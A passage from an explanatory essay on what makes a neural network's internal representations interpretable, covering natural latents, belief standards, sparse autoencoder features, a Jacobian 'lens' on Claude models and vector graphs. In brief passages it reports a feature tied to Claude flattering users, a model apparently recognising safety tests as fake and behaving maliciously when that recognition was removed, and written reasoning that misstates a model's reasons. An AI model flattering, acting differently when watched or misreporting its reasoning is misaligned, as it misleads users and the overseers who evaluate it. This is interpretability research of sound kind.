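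The theorem is stronger than a measured similarity because it explains why two observers must have matching variables, but its conditions are hard to meet. In the cloudy-weather graph, wetness mediates between rain and slipperiness, but it isn't redundant, because the road stays dry on one rainy day in ten and one wet road in five isn't slippery. If we instead look at a hundred small patches of the road, we may be able to tell from almost any one of them whether the road is wet. Whether wetness is a natural latent therefore depends on how we divide up the world, and the theorem assumes that Alice and Bob divide it the same way.

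The theorem also doesn't show that a trained network uses a natural latent when one exists. In a 2023 review of Wentworth's wider research programme, Chan, Lang and Jenner argued that its theorems were weaker than its main claims and that it lacked experiments. Even if *A* and *B* determine each other, their values may be reversed. Bob could record the chance of tails, just as the network in the XOR example read every 0 as 1.

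### Would success otherwise be a miracle?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi instead argue from success, adapting the *no-miracles argument* that Hilary Putnam and others used to defend scientific realism. According to this argument, scientific theories accurately predict things nobody had observed before, which would be a miracle if the theories were far from the truth. We should therefore conclude that they are approximately true and that words such as "electron" refer to real things.

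Ayonrinde and Jaburi say neural networks have a similar role to theories because they condense data and predict new cases. The networks' success would be miraculous if their internal states didn't at least approximately correspond to things in the world. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest this might also explain the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, since networks that predict better would get closer to the same structure.

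Reasoning shortcuts show that a system can succeed even when its learned variables don't match the variables in the world. The addition systems scored up to 99 for their sums and below 1 for their digits because the rule gave the same result for the wrong digits. In the two-bit task, 16 mappings succeed and only one is intended, so success alone is weak evidence that a system learned the intended one. Critics of the original argument similarly point out that even if every true theory succeeds, most successful theories could be false if there are many more false theories than true ones. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention Dawid and Hartmann's version of the argument, which avoids this mistake.

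Ayonrinde and Jaburi could reply that these systems succeeded only on the kind of question they were trained on, while their argument concerns novel predictions. This reply is partly convincing. The system that swaps the digits fails when it must say whether both bits are 1, and the car that confuses pedestrians with red lights fails when it is used as an ambulance. If a network succeeds at many tasks that depend on its concepts in different ways, it has fewer shortcuts available. But the argument then depends on which tasks the network has performed, and a long record of stopping for both pedestrians and red lights doesn't show that it can tell them apart.

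They also use the argument to support researchers' explanations of networks. If an explanation correctly predicts the activations in every layer, and those activations pass tests of representation under intervention, its success would be a miracle unless it roughly described how the network works. This test is stricter than matching outputs. However, Sutter and colleagues showed that a sufficiently flexible map can make many different algorithms pass intervention tests, so researchers must first restrict the map.

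Even if the no-miracles argument works, it shows only that a network's variables match something real, and people might have no concept for it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept *alien* if a machine relies on it and people cannot understand it, even with good explanations and tools. They think interpretability research depends on such concepts being rare or unimportant, but they present this as a conjecture, without arguing for it.

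## What properties does an interpretable representation need?

An interpretable representation needs more than a match with the world or a clear label, because a learned variable may match something for which people have no concept, and a variable with a familiar name may match nothing. Several authors have listed other requirements, but for different uses, such as writing a knowledge base, finding out what a language model believes or explaining a prediction to a user.

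### Representations that people write

In *What Is a Knowledge Representation?* (1993), Randall Davis, Howard Shrobe and Peter Szolovits describe five roles that a knowledge representation plays:

- It is a surrogate. A program reasons about the representation instead of acting on the thing itself, so its designers have to say what it stands for and how closely it matches.
- It is a set of commitments about what to pay attention to. Pearl's graph includes rain and wetness but leaves out temperature.
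- It is a partial theory of reasoning, because it determines which conclusions a program may draw and which ones it should.
- It is a medium for efficient computation, since a program has to reach its conclusions in time to use them.
- It is a medium in which people tell the program, and one another, about the world.

Someone who writes a knowledge base decides all of this and can explain her decisions. Training determines similar things in a neural network but leaves no record of them. A network can also reason well in a medium that no person has used to express anything. So the more recent lists concern representations that researchers have to discover.

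### Beliefs and goals instead of concepts

Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that researchers should try to find a system's *propositional attitudes*. A proposition is a claim that can be true or false, such as "it is hot outside". Believing it, wanting it to be true, supposing it for the sake of argument and giving it a probability of 0.5 are different attitudes to the same proposition.

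Much existing work looks only for concepts. If a researcher finds that "kill" and "humans" are both active in a system, the system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Knowing the proposition isn't enough either, because a system that represents an earthquake might believe that one has happened or have one as its goal.

Chalmers proposes *thought logging*, a long-term project to list a system's attitudes as they change. A log for a chess program might record that its goal is to win, that it assigns a probability of 0.8 to winning if it moves its queen to f8, and that it therefore adopts that move as a goal. A complete log is probably impossible, because anyone who believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*. The log would have to be limited to active judgements or the most important attitudes. Ideally, it would also give the system's reasons for each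 attitude and the mechanism behind it.

One objection is that machines have no minds and so can't believe or want anything. Chalmers answers that one can define these attitudes more broadly, so that a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has 70 degrees as its goal whether or not it has a mind. Another objection comes from externalism, the view that the content of a system's states depends partly on its surroundings. Chalmers suggests giving the logging system facts about the surroundings of the system it studies. If those facts aren't available, it could use a description such as "the clear liquid around here" in place of "water".

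Current methods are far from providing such a log. Meng and colleagues edited a language model so that it continued "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The edited model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, but it did not answer "the Eiffel Tower" when given "Rome has a tower called". The edit affected more than the one sentence, but not everything that a belief about the tower's location would affect.

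### Standards for a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards that an internal state should meet before we call it a belief. A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

The standard of *accuracy* requires that most of the claims the state marks as true are true, on topics where people know the answers and expect the model to have learned them, because beliefs should help explain why the model succeeds. But accuracy on a set of test sentences is weak evidence. Azaria and Mitchell had trained probes that seemed to detect whether a model took a sentence to be true. Their sentences included "Paris is the capital of France" but no negations such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, which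 is about chance. A probe that detected only whether the words in a sentence usually go together could fail in much the same way.

*Coherence* requires the state to work for combinations of sentences and to respect their logic. If it gives "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.9, it should give "Paris is not in France" 0.1. Researchers can check this without knowing which sentences are true. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but the probabilities for "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. But properties other than truth, such as whether most Westerners believe a sentence, can also pass this test.

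*Uniformity* requires the same method of reading a model's state to work for cities, numbers and people. Without it, researchers could read a model's beliefs only on topics where they had already trained a probe. Marks and Tegmark found different directions for the truth of positive and negated statements about cities, which is some evidence against uniformity in present models. Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity as a practical standard, and expect that with better tools, more complicated patterns will count as uniform.

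*Use* requires the model to rely on the state when it produces its output. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella to someone going out in the rain, but recommends a newspaper after researchers change its internal state to represent "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. The model was probably using that state. Use is harder to test for beliefs than Harding's use criterion is for grammar, because a belief's effect depends on what the system is trying to do. For example, a true belief can help an honest model tell the truth or help a deceptive model lie.

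### Explanations for researchers and for users

Ayonrinde and Jaburi set conditions for explanations of whole networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count an explanation as valid in mechanistic interpretability only if it is:

- model-level, so that it explains the network itself and not a larger product with added prompts and tools;
- ontic, so that it refers to things that really exist in the network and not to convenient fictions;
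- causal-mechanistic, so that it follows causes to effects step by step without gaps;
- falsifiable, so that some possible observation would count against it.

They also require *explanatory faithfulness*, which means the explanation must match the activations in every layer as well as the output. By this standard, the short rule for the pavement network is less faithful than the original formulas because it leaves out *a* and *b*.

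An explanation can meet all these conditions without establishing what any state refers to. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast causal-mechanistic explanations with explanations by purpose, such as "the heart is for pumping blood." Teleosemantic theories hold that a state's content depends on what the state is for, so someone who accepts such a theory needs an account of how training shaped the network as well as a description of its mechanism.

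Several valid explanations may remain, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a companion paper, discusses how to choose among them. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, the best explanation depends partly on the reader's existing concepts and what she wants to do with the explanation.

*Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) uses "interpretable representation" for an interface between a model's data and human concepts, usually a list of concepts marked 1 if present and 0 if absent. The concepts might be words in a text or regions of a photograph. The right choice depends above all on the audience. A shopper will understand "high sugar content" more easily than "70 g of sugar per 100 g". Also, if the concept is a content of exactly 70 g, then 0 g and 100 g are both marked 0.

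These representations must also do what they appear to do. An explanation program measures how much a region of a photograph matters by hiding it and recording how the prediction changes. One classifier gave a photograph an 83% probability of showing an Eskimo dog. Sokol and Flach hid every region but one. When they filled each hidden region with its own average colour, the probability was still 77%, but when they blacked the regions out, it fell to 9%. The average colours had preserved enough of the outlines for the classifier to recognise the dog, so a user who saw only the 77% would conclude that the hidden regions hardly mattered.

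The classifier may not divide photographs into these regions, so Sokol and Flach's representations can be easy to read without being part of the system's computation. A mechanistic explanation can describe that computation perfectly and still be unreadable.

### Seven properties, and how each can fail alone

The lists suggest seven properties, and an example can show that they are largely separate. Suppose a park uses a network to decide which paths to close. Ground sensors supply readings, and the network stores statements such as "the north path is icy". A short rule closes every path that these statements describe as icy or flooded, and a keeper can read the statements on a screen. This network has all seven properties, but small changes can remove them one at a time.

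*The parts combine to give truth conditions.* Suppose the network keeps only a list of active concepts, and the rule closes every path on the list. If the north path is icy and the south path is flooded, the list contains "north", "south", "icy" and "flooded". It would contain the same four concepts if the south path were icy and the north path flooded. The program closes the right paths either way, but the keeper doesn't know where to put the grit. To know that, she needs the concepts combined into a representation such as "the north path is icy", which is true in the first case and false in the second.

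*Something other than the label fixes the referent.* The manufacturer tests the program in a workshop, where a computer invents the sensor readings. The screen still shows "north path", so one could compare it with the real path and count the mistakes. But only the label makes that path the relevant one. An engineer could rename the paths after those in another park and nothing else would change. (This property is the hardest to separate from the possibility of error, because a state with no referent at all can't be wrong about anything.)

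*The system uses the representation.* The network might store correct statements and show them to the keeper, while another circuit uses the sensor readings directly to decide which paths to close. If that circuit follows the same rule, the statements still predict every closure. But if an engineer corrects a false statement, the path will stay closed, because the circuit doesn't use the statements.

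*The representation can be wrong.* The keeper could read a state as "ice, or a broken sensor, or anything else that switches this state on". The state has real causes and affects which paths the network closes, but under this reading it can never be wrong. If a sensor broke in July and the network closed a dry path, the keeper would have no reason from this reading to suspect a fault.

*Retraining produces the same representation.* Engineers retrain the network on the same records, starting from different random weights. The new network makes the same decisions but sorts hazards into "slippery for shoes" and "dangerous for wheels". Its statements may be true and useful, but the keeper has to learn a new vocabulary and can't compare this winter's log with the last. This requirement is more debatable than the others because two networks may really differ. Herrmann and Levinstein hesitate to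 demand that a model's beliefs stay consistent while training changes its weights. Getting different answers from applying one method twice to the *same* network is more worrying.

*The representation covers the system's behaviour.* The network might also respond to crowds, through activations that nobody has connected with a statement. If crowds cause 40 of every 100 closures, the statements about ice and floods are still correct but explain only the other 60.

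*A human reader can understand it.* The network could produce a million correct statements an hour or use distinctions that the keeper can't grasp. This property depends on the reader, since a soil scientist might understand statements that mean nothing to the keeper.

Accuracy isn't on this list because we can understand a representation that is mostly wrong. Herrmann and Levinstein need accuracy because they want beliefs to explain success, but an engineer may want to find the cause of a failure. Coherence belongs with the first property because parts that combine properly must follow the logic of words like "not" and "and".

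### Features from sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite another network's activations as a sum of a few simpler parts. In symbols, it approximates an activation vector *x* by

*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …,

where each *d* is a direction that stays the same for all inputs, and each *f* is a number that says how active that direction is for this input. Training makes the sum close to *x* while keeping nearly all the *f*'s at zero. Researchers call the directions features. They then look at the inputs that activate a feature and give it a label, or have a language model do so.

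Templeton and colleagues applied this method to the language model Claude 3 Sonnet in a 2024 study that Chalmers assesses. Their largest autoencoder had 34 million features, of which only about 100 were active at a time. Just under half of the features seemed interpretable, though Claude itself did the interpreting. One feature responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and to pictures of it. When the researchers amplified this feature, Claude kept talking about the bridge.

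Other bridges can activate the feature too, so its label needs testing. Suppose the feature is active on 80 of 90 passages about the Golden Gate Bridge and on 20 of 400 passages about other bridges. The label "Golden Gate Bridge" predicts the feature wrongly in 30 cases, 10 where it should have been active and 20 where it shouldn't. The label "bridge" is wrong in 390. The narrower label is much better, but this is the disjunction problem again, because collecting more passages won't settle whether the 20 are mistakes by the network or part of what the feature represents.

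Amplifying a feature can also fail to show what the feature represents. For example, one feature is active when Claude flatters its user. Chalmers points out that a model can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, so the feature may be a tendency to flatter rather than a representation of sycophancy. Amplifying it could produce more flattery in either case.

An interpretable representation also needs to be stable across training runs. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose, 2025) reports that autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on one part of the language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features when only the random starting weights changed. The language model stayed the same, so the differences came from the method. Each run may have found a reasonable way to divide the activations,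 but a feature that appears in one run and not in another is poor evidence that the network itself makes that division.

Barez and colleagues also discuss features that never activate, duplicate features, splitting and absorption. In splitting, a larger autoencoder replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones. In absorption, a general feature stops activating for cases that a more specific feature covers. For example, a feature for words that start with L might stay inactive for "London" because London has its own feature. The label "starts with L" would then seem right in almost every case but fail unpredictably.

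Even a perfect list of active features would only list concepts, without showing how they combine into propositions. Chalmers suggests combining sparse autoencoders with a method by Feng and colleagues, whose probes identify names and countries in a language model's activations and then match each name to its country. The result is a proposition such as "Greg lives in Italy" rather than the separate concepts "Greg" and "Italy". So far the method works only for a few kinds of proposition chosen in advance.

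### Words that a model is ready to say

In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which takes its labels from the model's own vocabulary. A language model keeps a vector for each position in a text, and each layer updates that vector. From the last layer's vector, the model calculates a score for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The researchers measured how a slight change to a vector in an earlier layer would affect these final vectors, at the same position and at all later ones. They averaged the effects over a thousand prompts:

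*J*ₗ = E[∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(*l*, *t*)], with *t*′ ≥ *t*.

Here *h*(*l*, *t*) is the vector in layer *l* at position *t*, and the derivative gives the effect of a small change. Multiplying a middle-layer vector by *J*ₗ and then applying the model's usual last step produces a ranking of tokens. The researchers call this tool the Jacobian lens, or J-lens.

Averaging over prompts separates the model's general tendency to produce a word from an effect specific to one context. If a direction raises the score of "lemon" by 2 in nearly every prompt, its average effect is close to 2. If it does so in only one prompt out of a thousand, the average is 0.002.

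The lens can show words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. At one point in the copied sentence, the lens showed "arithmetic" in earlier layers, then "nine" and "seven" in later ones. In another test, they asked the model to think of a sport, and the lens showed "Soccer" just before the model gave that answer. When they swapped the vector for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

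To test whether the lens picks out something special, the researchers divided the model's representations of concepts into two parts. One part was a combination of 16 lens vectors and accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the variation in the representation. Swapping that part for another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest did this in only 5% of trials, and never when the researchers stopped the change from spreading back into the lens vectors. The model therefore uses the small readable part to report a concept.

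The model also uses information that the lens doesn't show. Gurnee and colleagues gave it a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. It correctly continued with "unacceptable", but "adjective" didn't appear in the lens. When they asked it which part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared at three positions in the same passage. The model followed the grammar both times, so it can use a property without the property's name appearing in the lens. In general, the readable part accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the activations. Without it, the models still wrote fluently and made many automatic inferences but struggled with more complex reasoning.

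This makes the lens useful for auditing a model's deliberate reasoning but not for ruling out other influences. In some safety tests, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional", as if the model recognised that it was being tested. Removing these representations sometimes led the model to behave maliciously when it had not done so before. But like the park's list of concepts, a list of words doesn't show what each one applies to. "Fake" could describe an email, a company or the whole situation. The basic lens also misses concepts that take more than one token to express.

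The lens connects a direction to a word by measuring an effect on the model, which improves on a label that an engineer makes up. But it doesn't measure the connection between the word and the world. If a model learned from its training texts to use "frost" for dew, the lens would still label the corresponding direction "frost".

### Descriptions in sentences

Sentences solve the problem of combination, since "the test is fake" and "the email is fake" are different sentences. Many models now write out their reasoning before answering, and Chalmers notes that this gives us propositions without further decoding. But he cites evidence from Turpin and colleagues that such reasoning often misstates the model's reasons for its answer, and it probably omits much of what happens inside the model.

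Other methods start from the activations. Two that Barez and colleagues survey are Patchscopes, which uses a language model to explain its own intermediate activations, and LatentQA, which trains a language model to describe activations in words. The describing model, like a powerful probe, may add information that isn't in the activation. If it receives an activation from the park network and writes "the north path is icy, so people may fall", the activation may represent only the ice, and the model may have added the risk of falling from its general knowledge.

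To train or test a describer, researchers need activations whose content they already know. Chalmers calls training a model to report its internal states "just the thought-logging problem all over again". Researchers can partly avoid this problem by putting a state into the model themselves. Gurnee and colleagues told a model that somebody might have implanted a thought, inserted the lens vector for a concept such as "lightning", and asked the model what it noticed. It named the inserted concept in most trials. When they inserted the part of a concept that lies outside the lens vectors, the model rarely reported it, even at several times the strength. A model may thus be able to report a small part of its activations fairly reliably but very little of the rest.

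### Graphs whose nodes hold vectors

Eric Drexler proposed in 2021 that AI systems should store knowledge in graphs whose nodes and links carry learned vectors. He calls these graphs *quasilinguistic neural representations*. The graph would serve as the grammar, with vectors in place of words. Training would shape both, and systems could look up, compare and correct pieces of the graph without retraining.

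Such a graph could record that a lorry hit a pram by linking two nodes, and the direction of the link would distinguish this from the pram hitting the lorry. Drexler expects separate nodes and subgraphs to stand for separate things, so people could translate them into English with some loss of meaning. In the worst case he considers plausible, people could tell that part of a graph was about stars and not molecules, but not what information about stars it contained.

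This is a design argument, and it has the same limits as the sprinkler graph. The way parts combine is explicit, but nothing in the graph determines what the vector at a node refers to. A readable store also wouldn't guarantee a readable system. Drexler mentions that a network could absorb frequently used knowledge from the store into its weights. Correcting the store would then not correct what the weights had already absorbed.

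The table compares the four approaches.

| Property | Sparse autoencoder features | J-lens words | Descriptions in sentences | Graphs of vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts combine | mostly not | no, a list of words | yes | yes, by design |
| Referent apart from label | partly tested with texts and pictures | tested for the word, not the world | only if checked separately | not supplied by the graph |
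| Used by the system | shown for some features | yes: 59% of swaps work, against 5% outside | not shown by the description | only if the system relies on the store |
| Can be wrong | once the content is settled | yes, if the word's meaning is settled | yes | yes, once nodes have referents |
| Stable | 30% of features shared between runs | same vocabulary, but training changes what is active | depends on the describer too | untested |
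| Covers behaviour | incomplete | complex reasoning more than automatic processing | incomplete | depends on what stays in the weights |
| Readable | just under half of features | yes, for single tokens | yes | perhaps only the topic |

The methods have partly complementary strengths, so researchers might combine them. They could use the lens to find a state that affects the model's reasoning, have a describer propose a full sentence for it, and test the sentence by changing the state. They would still need evidence from outside the model for the second property.

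### When the world doesn't divide along our words

A representation that fits the world can be hard to read because people have no word for what it tracks. Suppose one state in the park network, *K*, responds to a particular combination of damp, shade and loose soil. Such ground ices over in cold weather and turns to mud in warm weather, so *K* is useful to the network in every season. The keeper's nearest word for it is "damp". Over 100 mornings, *K* is active on 40 and the ground is damp on 45, but the two coincide on only 30. If she labels *K* "damp", she will be wrong on 25 mornings, 10 when *K* is active but the ground isn't damp and 15 when the ground is damp but *K* is inactive.

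The engineers could force the network to use "damp" instead of *K*. The keeper could then read the state correctly, but the network would either lose the information *K* provided on those 25 mornings or still encode it, hidden in the exact scores, as concept bottleneck models can. The engineers could also write a long definition of *K*, which would be accurate but tiring to use.

Or they could give *K* a new name and take the keeper to see examples. People often extend their concepts this way, as Rudolf Clausius did when he coined the word "entropy" in 1865. Chalmers likewise allows for propositions that our language can't express and suggests developing new notation for them. The keeper could refer to *K*-ground before she understood it, much as Kripke's man refers to Feynman while knowing almost nothing about him. Learning to predict which mornings will activate *K* would take her longer.

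Nobody knows how common such states are. Slightly more than half of the features in Claude 3 Sonnet had no clear interpretation, but some of these may be products of the autoencoder, and others may have a simple meaning that Claude missed when it labelled them. The Othello network's representation of the board also seemed obscure until researchers tried "mine" and "theirs" as labels. The J-lens can't measure how common such states are, because it finds only states that correspond to a token in the model's vocabulary. A model could therefore contain any number of states like *K* even if every word the J-lens produced made sense.

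Some distinctions are easier to show than to describe. Drexler gives the example of face vectors, which may have around a hundred dimensions. Describing how two similar faces differ would take many words, but anyone can see the difference in a pair of pictures. For sensory content, interpretability tools could let people look at examples and vary them. This works less well for a state that tracks a pattern in the prices of thousands of goods, because people have no practice at recognizing such patterns.

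Letting users choose the concepts avoids unfamiliar ones, and Sokol and Flach report that image regions people pick out usually mean more to them than regions found by software. But this approach requires a person's attention for each new use, and it can hide a distinction that the system makes. How much this matters depends on what the reader has to decide, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi say of explanations generally. The label "damp" is enough for a keeper who wants to know roughly why a path is closed. An engineer who has to guarantee that the network will close every dangerous path needs a more accurate label, because on 10 mornings out of 100 the state is active when, going by the label, it should be inactive.
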